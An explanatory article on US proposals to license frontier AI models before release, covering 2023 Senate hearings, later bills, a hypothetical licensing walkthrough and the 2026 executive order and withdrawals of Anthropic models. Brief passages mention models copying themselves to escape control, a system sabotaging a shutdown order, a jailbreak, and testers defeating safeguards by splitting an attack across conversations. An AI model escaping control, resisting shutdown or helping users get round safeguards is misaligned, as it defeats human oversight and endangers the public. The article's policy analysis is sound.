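# Government approval before the release of advanced AI models: licensing proposals and the party politics around them

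## What government approval means and where the idea came from

Government approval of AI models is a proposed rule that would bar companies from releasing their most capable models until a public authority approves them. Supporters usually compare it with the rules for medicines and aircraft, which manufacturers cannot sell in the United States until a federal agency approves them. No US law imposes such a rule on AI, but in 2026 the federal government in practice decided when some models came out, which raised the question of whether Congress should write that power into law. Some Republican politicians support the proposal, although their party's leaders have opposed most other regulation of AI.

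### Frontier models, release and approval

The rule would cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. A general-purpose model learns from a broad range of data, and people can use it for many tasks, from writing software to summarizing contracts. A system that only designs drug molecules does not count as a frontier model, however dangerous its output.

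In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models that *could* threaten public safety on a large scale, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They chose "could" because a regulator has to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what those models can do. They suggested the amount of computation used in training as a first filter, and conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

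Release can also take several forms. A developer can offer a model as a chatbot or through an interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. In both cases the model stays on computers the developer controls, and the developer can withdraw it. A developer can also let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but then nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

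Staff may also use a model for weeks before the public hears about it. Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to internal use on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it, according to its *System Card* (2026). A rule that applied only to public release would not cover this internal use. It would also not address theft, since a thief who copies the weights has the model whether or not the company released it.

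*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal modeled on US aircraft certification, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval. The regulator bases its decision on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety, and the company has to produce that evidence. A licensing regime is the permanent legal system for making such decisions, under which an authority can grant approval, attach conditions to it, refuse it or later withdraw it.

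### Who can stop a release

Government approval is one of the stricter possible rules for advanced AI models. The rules differ in what they require of developers and, above all, in who can block the release of a finished model.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may invite testers in | Only the developer |
| Disclosure | Report specified facts about its models, training runs or tests | Only the developer |
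| Mandatory testing | Submit the model to a test before release | Only the developer, once the test is over |
| Approval of each release | Show that the model is safe enough, then wait for a decision | A public authority, model by model |
| Approval of training | Get permission before training starts, and usually again before release | A public authority, before the model exists |
| Ban | Stop | The law itself, which leaves no official free to say yes |

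Mandatory testing is easy to confuse with approval because both require a company by law to submit its model before release. Under a testing rule, however, the company may release the model even if the results are alarming. The testers can warn the company and the government, but officials would need some other legal power to block the release.

One option between the two, discussed by Anderljung and colleagues, is a supervisory authority that finds and punishes developers who break safety standards. The prospect of a penalty may change what companies release. But developers do not need the authority's permission before a release, and a fine will not remove a model's weights from the internet if they are already there.

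Governments could also require approval earlier, before a model is trained. *Certified Safe* proposes that a company get authorization before any training run above some large amount of computation. The authorization would cover the model's design, its expected capabilities and the security around it. The main reason for acting this early is that a foreign state could steal the weights of a finished but unreleased model and gain as much as if it had paid for the training itself.

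All of these rules apply before anyone is harmed, while liability applies afterward, when injured people sue and a court decides whether the developer must pay. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, drew this contrast at a hearing in May 2023, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He said that the buyer of a faulty ladder can sue its maker, but that for AI he wanted an agency that issues a license "and can take it away".

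Liability can make a company more careful by making risks more costly, but it gives no official a say over a release. American drug law once left safety testing to the manufacturers. In 1937 a company tested a new liquid medicine for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and it killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. Liability and government approval can coexist, and a license need not protect its holder from lawsuits.

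### The licensing proposals of 2023

Licensing of AI came before the Senate in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On April 19, Jason Matheny, president of the research organization RAND, told the Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, "I think we need a licensing regime." The transcript shows that his main concern was national security. He feared that others would steal American models, or download them freely, and use them to build cyber and biological weapons. He wanted the government to be able to stop models above a certain size and capability from spreading around the world, and to require guarantees of security before anyone deployed them.

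In his prepared statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) had asked for less. He proposed that the government use the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over industry for national defense, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. He offered example thresholds of 1,000 AI chips, 10<sup>27</sup> bit operations and 100 billion parameters. The rule would have required disclosure without giving anyone the power to refuse a release.

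The same hearing also covered the strictest option, a ban. A group of AI experts and industry leaders had just signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development, in effect a temporary ban. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, thought it more dangerous to pause while rivals caught up than to continue, and none of the three witnesses supported a pause. Matheny said a verifiable international agreement to stop would be close to impossible. He saw licensing as a way to control the technology while the United States kept its lead.

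At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for specific reforms. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted models to pass tests before deployment, such as a check on whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would conduct audits.

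The other witnesses disagreed. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, proposed a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before any widespread deployment, and an agency that could recall a model later. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted the law to regulate particular uses of AI, such as its use in elections, instead of the underlying technology. She pointed out that regulators already had authority in their own fields. Her approach would leave the decision to release a general-purpose model to its developer and regulate those who apply it.

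Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that his licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the far more powerful systems he expected. In his written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. Registration is a form of disclosure, so a government could have adopted that wording without gaining the power to refuse permission.

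For a while the idea seemed to be gaining support. At another Senate hearing later that year, a senator said he saw bipartisan agreement forming on rules that included a licensing regime for companies doing high-risk AI work, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*. Bills followed, but no licensing law passed.

### The Biden order and its repeal

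The federal government's first binding step, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required developers of very large models to report to the government but created no power to refuse a release. This put the order closer to Matheny's written statement than to his spoken one. The reporting duties had little immediate effect, because no existing model had passed the order's computing threshold when *Certified Safe* came out in 2024. Any testing that developers did before release was still voluntary.

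President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The repeal ended a duty to inform the government. The order had not included an approval rule, though critics expected it to lead to one. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the order had laid the groundwork for "regulatory certifications".

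Cruz made that remark on May 8, 2025, at a hearing where Altman was again a witness. The Senate Commerce Committee's official transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows that Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

This answer appears to reverse what Altman had said two years earlier, but Cruz had loaded the question with the phrase "heavy handed". Much of Altman's explanation concerned access to training data, chips and computing infrastructure, and nobody asked him about a license for only the most powerful models. When Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked a few minutes later whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no. He added that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid it could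 go too far.

Still, his view had changed, most clearly in the order of the steps he proposed. In 2023 he wanted a new agency to hold developers to safety standards, with tests that a model must pass. In 2025 he wanted the industry to work out its own standards first, which a government body could then adopt. Asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards, he said no, though he added that the institute could be helpful.

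Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, also told the Senate Commerce Committee that preapproval requirements "would really slow innovation", and Schatz said he knew of nobody on the Democratic side who was proposing European-style preapproval. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Altman called the Trump administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process". His praise for a voluntary review does not mean that he supports licensing again.

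### Mythos and the White House

A private company's decision put the question before the White House. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained Claude Mythos Preview and did not plan to make it generally available. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its exceptional security, and allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company limited access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers could exploit them.

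Anthropic was in discussions with US officials about Mythos, but the company itself chose to restrict access to the model. The Anthropic system card states that the company's internal safety policy did not require the restriction, and no licensing law would have prevented Anthropic from selling Mythos to everyone. One company's caution could not settle the matter for long. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the capabilities of Mythos by early May.

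The White House was by then considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, and its officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. They had not settled how much power to claim. Some wanted the government to have first access to new models without being able to block a release. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, described something much closer to approval. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that models should be released once developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug".

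Mythos may have sped up this work more than it started it. One source told Axios that a related plan predated the model's release (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). That plan called for Pentagon-led safety tests of the AI that federal, state and local governments use, whereas the order under discussion covered models meant for the public. The discussions resulted in Executive Order 14409.

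Since then, the debate has had three positions. Supporters of approval want a public authority to be able to block a release, because some releases cannot be undone. Supporters of mandatory testing want the government to learn what a model can do before the public gets it, but would let the developer decide whether to release it. Opponents of both would rely on voluntary cooperation and existing law, because they expect compulsory checks to slow American companies in their competition with China.

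## How a licensing regime could be designed

A law requiring approval would have to specify which models need it, when the regulator intervenes, what evidence the company must provide, and what happens if the regulator decides late or makes a mistake. Many of the answers now under discussion come from two documents.

"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gives three reasons why frontier models need rules of their own. A model can have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted or noticed, its developer struggles to prevent misuse once many people use it, and its abilities can spread quickly to people who ignore the safeguards. The paper concludes that governments need a process for setting safety standards, information about what developers are doing, and a way to make them comply, for which licensing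 is one option. Its proposed standards follow the order a license application would take. Developers would assess the model's dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, choose a form of release that fits the risk, and keep monitoring the model afterward.

*Certified Safe* describes a full licensing procedure. The company first applies for permission to train, and its application includes a forecast of how the model's abilities will grow during training. While the model trains, the regulator writes a "certification basis", a list of requirements the finished model must meet, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card stating the conditions of release.

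Members of Congress have since written their own versions. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a short outline, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, available from Blumenthal's office. In December 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Hawley and Blumenthal followed in September 2025 with a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. House members introduced two more bills on July 23, 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the *FRONTIER Act*, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the *AI Kill Switch Act*.

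### What triggers a review

No regulator can examine every model, so the law needs a way to decide which models to cover before anyone has tested them. The most common criterion is training compute, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before starting it. The Romney bill, the Risk Evaluation Act and the FRONTIER Act all set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

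A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. In 2024 *Certified Safe* reported that training compute was growing more than fourfold a year and that algorithms were improving similarly fast. If better algorithms cut the computation a given ability requires to a quarter each year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> the year after. Models as dangerous as those the threshold once covered will then fall below it. As computing budgets grow, more models that are well behind the frontier will also exceed it.

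The bills differ in who could correct this. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the threshold to exempt ordinary models, but could not lower it to cover a dangerous model trained with less computation. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Department propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security rewrite the definition every year. That bill covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, so the amount of computation needed to reach the threshold would rise automatically as computing gets cheaper.

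A trigger based on measured capability would target the danger directly, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether the legal requirement applied. A regulator could address this by using compute to decide which models need a short test, and the results of that test to decide which need a full review. The federal government's 2026 voluntary framework relies on a classified capability measure.

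Developer size is easier to check, since revenue and spending appear in a company's accounts, and a size threshold exempts small firms. The FRONTIER Act combines size with compute. It defines a "large" developer as one that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, and only these companies would need continuing assessment by an outside organization. Because a company must meet both conditions, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion but had no revenue would fall into neither tier, however capable its model. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, since it covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous calendar year.

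The law could also base its requirements on how people use a model. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of use-based rules want to leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of model-based rules want developers to carry the burden so that everyone else can use AI freely. Use-based rules can be the more burdensome of the two. The Blumenthal–Hawley outline covered both general-purpose models like GPT-4 and high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Facial recognition does not need a frontier model, so the outline would have applied to many companies that have never trained one.

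Altered copies of a model are hard to regulate under any trigger. The Romney bill would have treated anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further for a particular purpose) as its developer, so a start-up that adapted a downloaded model to read hospital records might have had to file the same notice as the company that built it. But if the law ignores alterations, a company can get a weaker version approved and strengthen it later. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report only after a "substantial modification", such as publishing the weights, and would leave Commerce to write the criteria.

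### A license to train or a license to release

An analysis in Lawfare divides the making of a frontier model into three stages that the law could license: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. For the hardware stage, Congress has seen only proposals lighter than licensing. The Romney bill would have required owners to report any data center able to perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a center would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days.

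A training license lets the regulator act before there is a model to steal or misuse, but the decision has to rest on the company's forecast of what the model will be able to do, and models sometimes gain abilities in unexpected jumps. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends testing the partly trained model at intervals to estimate its capability. If the results far exceed the forecast, the regulator can ask for stronger security or stop the run. Licensing training also means a second round of paperwork, and it requires tracking large amounts of computing so that companies can't train in secret.

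A license for release alone is simpler, because the regulator judges a finished model and companies can abandon failed experiments without filing an application. But the Romney bill and the Risk Evaluation Act both define deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, which leaves out use by the developer's own staff. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use first among the five problems with its own scheme. The FRONTIER Act has no license, but its outside assessments would cover internal use, and its emergency orders could suspend both internal use and training.

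### What the developer hands over

Every design requires test results. Under the Romney bill, Commerce would have designed the test, the company would have run it, and Commerce would have graded the results against a standard rubric. This saves the government money, but it lets the company practice on the test before submitting results. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department would organize the testing, including attacks by red teams, experts who try to break a model's safeguards as a skilled adversary would. The department could also demand the model's code, training data and weights. Officials would then have evidence that did not come from the company, but they might also hold a second copy of material that foreign intelligence services would like to steal. *Certified Safe* recommends that regulators have their own information and personnel security in place before such a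 regime begins.

Tests cover only the risks that their designers thought of, so a regulator might also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a company might claim that its model, offered only through its own servers, will not give a novice substantial help in making a nerve agent. It would then have to show either that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the model refuses such requests and monitoring catches the users who get around the refusals.

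A safety case makes the company look for gaps in its own reasoning. But it makes applications hard to compare, and a regulator with fewer experts than the applicant may overlook a missing step in the argument. The certification basis in *Certified Safe* is closer to a checklist, which is easier to apply consistently and to defend in court. However, somebody has to write a list that is specific, testable and complete, and find a reliable experiment for every item. *Certified Safe* counts both tasks among the main unsolved problems.

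The application would also need a security plan, because someone who steals the model's weights can remove safeguards that worked in testing. Regulators could also examine the company's daily operations. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that rules can constrain the development and deployment process in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

### Who decides, and by what standard

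Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a new independent body whose staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. The later bills give the work to existing departments. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, weighs two other candidates: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and private auditors licensed by the government. In either case, Sexton wants to keep models that fail their review off the market.

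CAISI would have clear legal authority and easier access to classified information. Sexton worries that agencies can take years to decide while developers release new models every few months, and that a president could use the power for reasons other than safety. Sexton also thinks CAISI needs at least $100 million a year, compared with its current budget of $15 million. The Romney bill would have authorized $50 million for its new office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules on hiring and pay.

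Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire a private assessor, called an "independent verification organization" and licensed by Commerce, to report on its safety practices at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it was fixing any problems, and the assessor would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. Since developers would choose and pay their assessors, Sexton fears the assessors would approve them without real scrutiny. The bill partly addresses this by revoking an assessor's license if a model it had verified fell short of the standard, unless the assessor had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. But the bill would also protect assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of willful misconduct.

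Whoever decides whether to grant a license needs a definition of "safe enough". Under the 2023 outline, a license would have depended on whether the company maintained programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. An inspector can verify that a company maintains these programs, but the company can still build a dangerous model.

The Romney bill's test was based on a model's effects. It compared what people could do with the model to a baseline. The baseline was a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without any covered frontier model. If it had instead included models already on the market, each risky release would have made the next one look harmless by comparison.

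The FRONTIER Act sets a cost-benefit standard for its assessors, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In the simplest case, a model passes if *B* > *p* × *L*, where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause. With an expected benefit of $10 billion and a possible loss of $200 billion, a model passes if the probability is 4 percent but fails at 6 percent. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely. The formula also allows more risk from a model with greater expected benefits, although the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit.

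### Deadlines, and what silence means

The Romney bill would have given Commerce 90 days to complete a review. That period would have started only when the office accepted the company's notice, so delays in accepting it could have lengthened the wait. For a company that releases a new model every four months, 90 days is three quarters of the time between releases.

What happens if the regulator misses its 90-day deadline matters as much as the deadline itself. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed office either lets models through unexamined or hastily refuses them on the last day to be safe. US drug law began with automatic approval under the 1938 act, which gave the FDA 60 days to reject a new drug. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, the company bears the whole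 burden of delay, and officials can block a model without giving a reason that a court could examine.

The Romney bill prohibited only the release of a model that Commerce had already banned. It did not clearly require companies to wait during a review, though the department could have set timelines by regulation. The Risk Evaluation Act has no deadline. A company could not release its model until it had supplied whatever the Energy Department requested, so an official could hold up a release without refusing it by continuing to ask for more. To prevent both release before a review is finished and open-ended delay, a legislature could let the regulator extend its deadline once, with written reasons, after which the dispute would go to a judge.

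### Conditions, monitoring and withdrawal

A regulator can approve a narrower release than the company requested. Anderljung and colleagues expected many models to fall between unrestricted release and no release, and thought developers could offer these models after adding safeguards. A license could limit who may use the model and for what purposes, or require the company to keep it on its own servers.

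A license could require staged release. Sexton wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get each new model first, as Anthropic voluntarily arranged for Mythos. Early users get a head start on their competitors as well as on attackers, so companies will compete for early access. Each additional early user makes a leak more likely. Publishing the weights can only be the last stage.

A regulator approves a model based on what is known at the time, but users keep discovering new abilities and new ways around safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers repeat the risk assessment whenever significant new information appears. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of weights or a loss of control over a model, within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the incident put people in imminent danger of death or serious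 injury.

The government needs a way to stop a model already in use if it learns of a serious enough danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days against a model that appeared to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order could follow for 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover altered versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. The expiry dates prevent a hasty suspension from becoming permanent through neglect. Sexton also wants expiry dates on any decision to block a release.

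The AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. When writing the rules, Homeland Security would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving users to an earlier version. Those steps matter if a hospital or power company depends on the model. None of these measures would work on model weights that other people have already downloaded.

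### Appeals and penalties

An order that lapses as soon as the company objects cannot stop an emergency, but if the order stays in force through a long appeal, an official's mistake can ruin a product. Both House bills keep the order in force during an appeal. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the department would have five days to answer. If it did not answer, the request would be denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The FRONTIER Act would give the company a hearing and a ruling within 30 days of applying for one. The company could go to court only after a final order, except on constitutional claims. The Romney bill allowed a second review and an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each lasting up to 90 days, so a company that used both could have waited about nine months from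 its first notice.

Fines have to be large enough to matter to some of the richest companies in the world. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, less than 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. Such a company might treat the fine as a fee for early release. The Romney bill and the FRONTIER Act therefore add prison terms of up to ten years, for knowingly deploying a prohibited model and for willfully violating an emergency order.

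### Which proposals in Congress require approval

Of the four proposals from Blumenthal and Hawley or from the House in 2026, only the 2023 outline calls for licensing, and the other three would not require approval before release. The Romney bill came closer to licensing than those three because it would have let an official refuse approval.

| Proposal | Trigger | Authority | Standard | Deadline | Penalty | Approval before release? |
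|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley outline (2023) | General-purpose models like GPT-4; high-risk uses | New independent body | Company maintains risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting | None | No amount given | Yes, through a license, though perhaps for the company and not for each model |
| Romney bill (2024) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology or cyber | Commerce Department | Company has sufficiently reduced weapons and cyber risks | 90 days | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | No, but Commerce could prohibit a release |
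| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Energy Department | No pass mark; company must take part and hand over materials | None | At least $1 million a day | No; mandatory testing |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with added duties by revenue and spending | Commerce Department and licensed private assessors | Assessors: benefits outweigh catastrophic risk. Emergency orders: imminent catastrophic risk | None before release; orders last 45 or 90 days | Up to $1 million a day for most violations; up to $10 million a day and 10 years in prison for defying an order | No |
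| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Computing worth more than $100 million and yearly revenue of at least $500 million | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident has occurred | None before release; 5 days to answer a company's petition | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for violations involving an order | No |

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 outline, which was never a bill, is too short to show exactly what a license would have covered. It mentions "companies seeking licenses" and would have required companies to register information about their models, which could mean one license per company. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that backed the outline, interpreted it as requiring licenses for advanced models themselves. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the key elements of licensing still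 needed to be defined.

Two years later the same senators proposed a weaker measure, the Risk Evaluation Act. A company would have to take part in testing to release its model, but it could release the model whatever the results. The bill could still lead to licensing, since the Energy Department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements. As of June 2026, the bill had not advanced since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to the bill tracker LegisLetter (2025).

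The FRONTIER Act has a rule that resembles a license. Large developers could not develop or deploy a frontier model without keeping a current disclosure statement on file and paying a fee. But the statement covers details such as the company's address, owners and contact persons, and the Commerce Department would have no power to reject it because of the model's risks. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide whether to block a model before its public release. In September 2026, the bill tracker LegiScan (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

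The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would apply only after something had gone wrong, such as an incident that killed ten people or a system that sabotaged an order to shut it down. The Romney bill expired when the congressional term ended in January 2025. In the summer of 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reported in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* that the Senate Commerce Committee planned to take up frontier AI legislation within weeks.

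### One model from training to license

A hypothetical law could combine the stages of *Certified Safe* with the Romney bill's 90-day deadline and Sexton's staged release. A company would need one license to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and another to release it. If the regulator missed its deadline, the application would count as refused and the company could appeal immediately.

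On January 10, 2028, a company called Larch applies to train a model, Larch-3, with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It submits a security plan and a forecast of what the model will be able to do at each of four checkpoints, one after every 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The regulator makes Larch reduce the number of employees who can copy the weights, then authorizes the run on February 14. Training begins on March 1.

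At the second checkpoint, on May 3, the half-trained model can already break into test networks that Larch had expected only the finished model to defeat. The regulator allows training to continue but adds a requirement to the certification basis that hired testers must fail in at least 99 percent of their attempts to get useful help with an attack on a power grid. Training ends on July 12.

Larch applies for its release license on August 14. The regulator accepts the application a week later, so its decision is due by November 19. On September 25 the model fails the power-grid test because testers get useful help in 62 of 2,000 attempts, and the limit is 20. Most of the successful testers had split the attack into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several conversations. Larch adds a monitor that checks each user's conversations together. On October 23 a different team makes 2,000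 new attempts and gets useful help in 14.

The model has now narrowly passed. With 14 successes in 2,000 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.2 percent, so the true rate could still be over the limit. On November 12, the regulator grants a conditional license rather than insist on a larger test. For the first 60 days, only 40 vetted utilities and security companies may use Larch-3. On January 11, 2029, Larch may open it to the public through its own servers, unless the regulator objects in writing. Larch must keep the monitor running and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It may not publish the weights, and it needs a new license if further training adds more than 10 percent to the original computation.

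The proposals in Congress would have treated the failed test differently. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, Larch could have released the model the next morning if it had cooperated with the testers. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could have done the same if it published its risk assessments. If Larch were big enough to need an assessor, the assessor would have sent Commerce regular reports, and an extra one within seven days if the result overturned an earlier favorable finding. But Commerce could have blocked the release only if it judged that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would have given officials no power over the model until an incident occurred. Under the Romney bill, Commerce could have prohibited the release because of the September result, and Larch would have needed the October retest to get the decision reversed.

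## How the US government came to control releases in 2026 without a licensing law

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for 19 days. It asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of its own newest models, and OpenAI did so for 13 days. Congress had passed no licensing law, and President Trump had just signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

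### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Much of it aims to protect government networks, and services such as rural hospitals and community banks, from AI-assisted hacking. Section 3, on the release of new models, gave a group of departments 60 days to design a review process.

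For the first step of the review, officials had to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. Because the threshold is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model is above it. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was bad at hacking would not qualify.

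A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public does. The developer and the government choose these partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. If a company planned to give a group of banks and power companies early access on October 1, for example, officials could start testing on September 1. The order does not set how long the partners have the model before everyone else, and it attaches no consequence to a bad test result.

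Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Formally, the order created only voluntary testing, though it still divided Republicans. The disclaimer limits only what officials may set up under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, although section 3 had given it only a consulting role.

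The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers might decline to take part in the voluntary review, the secret criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA would both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, because they do not depend on AI developers for money. It also recommended that the government publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order has none.

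### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the order and almost two months before the review process was due. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive security work.

A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified officials several times before releasing Fable and that they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic itself said the government had explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), though any such approval lasted three days.

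Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already tense. A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened the company with export controls after learning that an organization abroad had access to Mythos. The White House said the organization had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the concern was apparently about a South Korean telecommunications provider. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the access without needing a threat.

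On the night of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report on a jailbreak of the new model, a way of prompting it that gets around its safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that night and the next morning. Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that the government did not describe.

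Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the models without a license from the Commerce Department. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Export lawyers call this kind of letter an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as a way to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a license to export something. The essay finds the legal basis for this use novel and uncertain.

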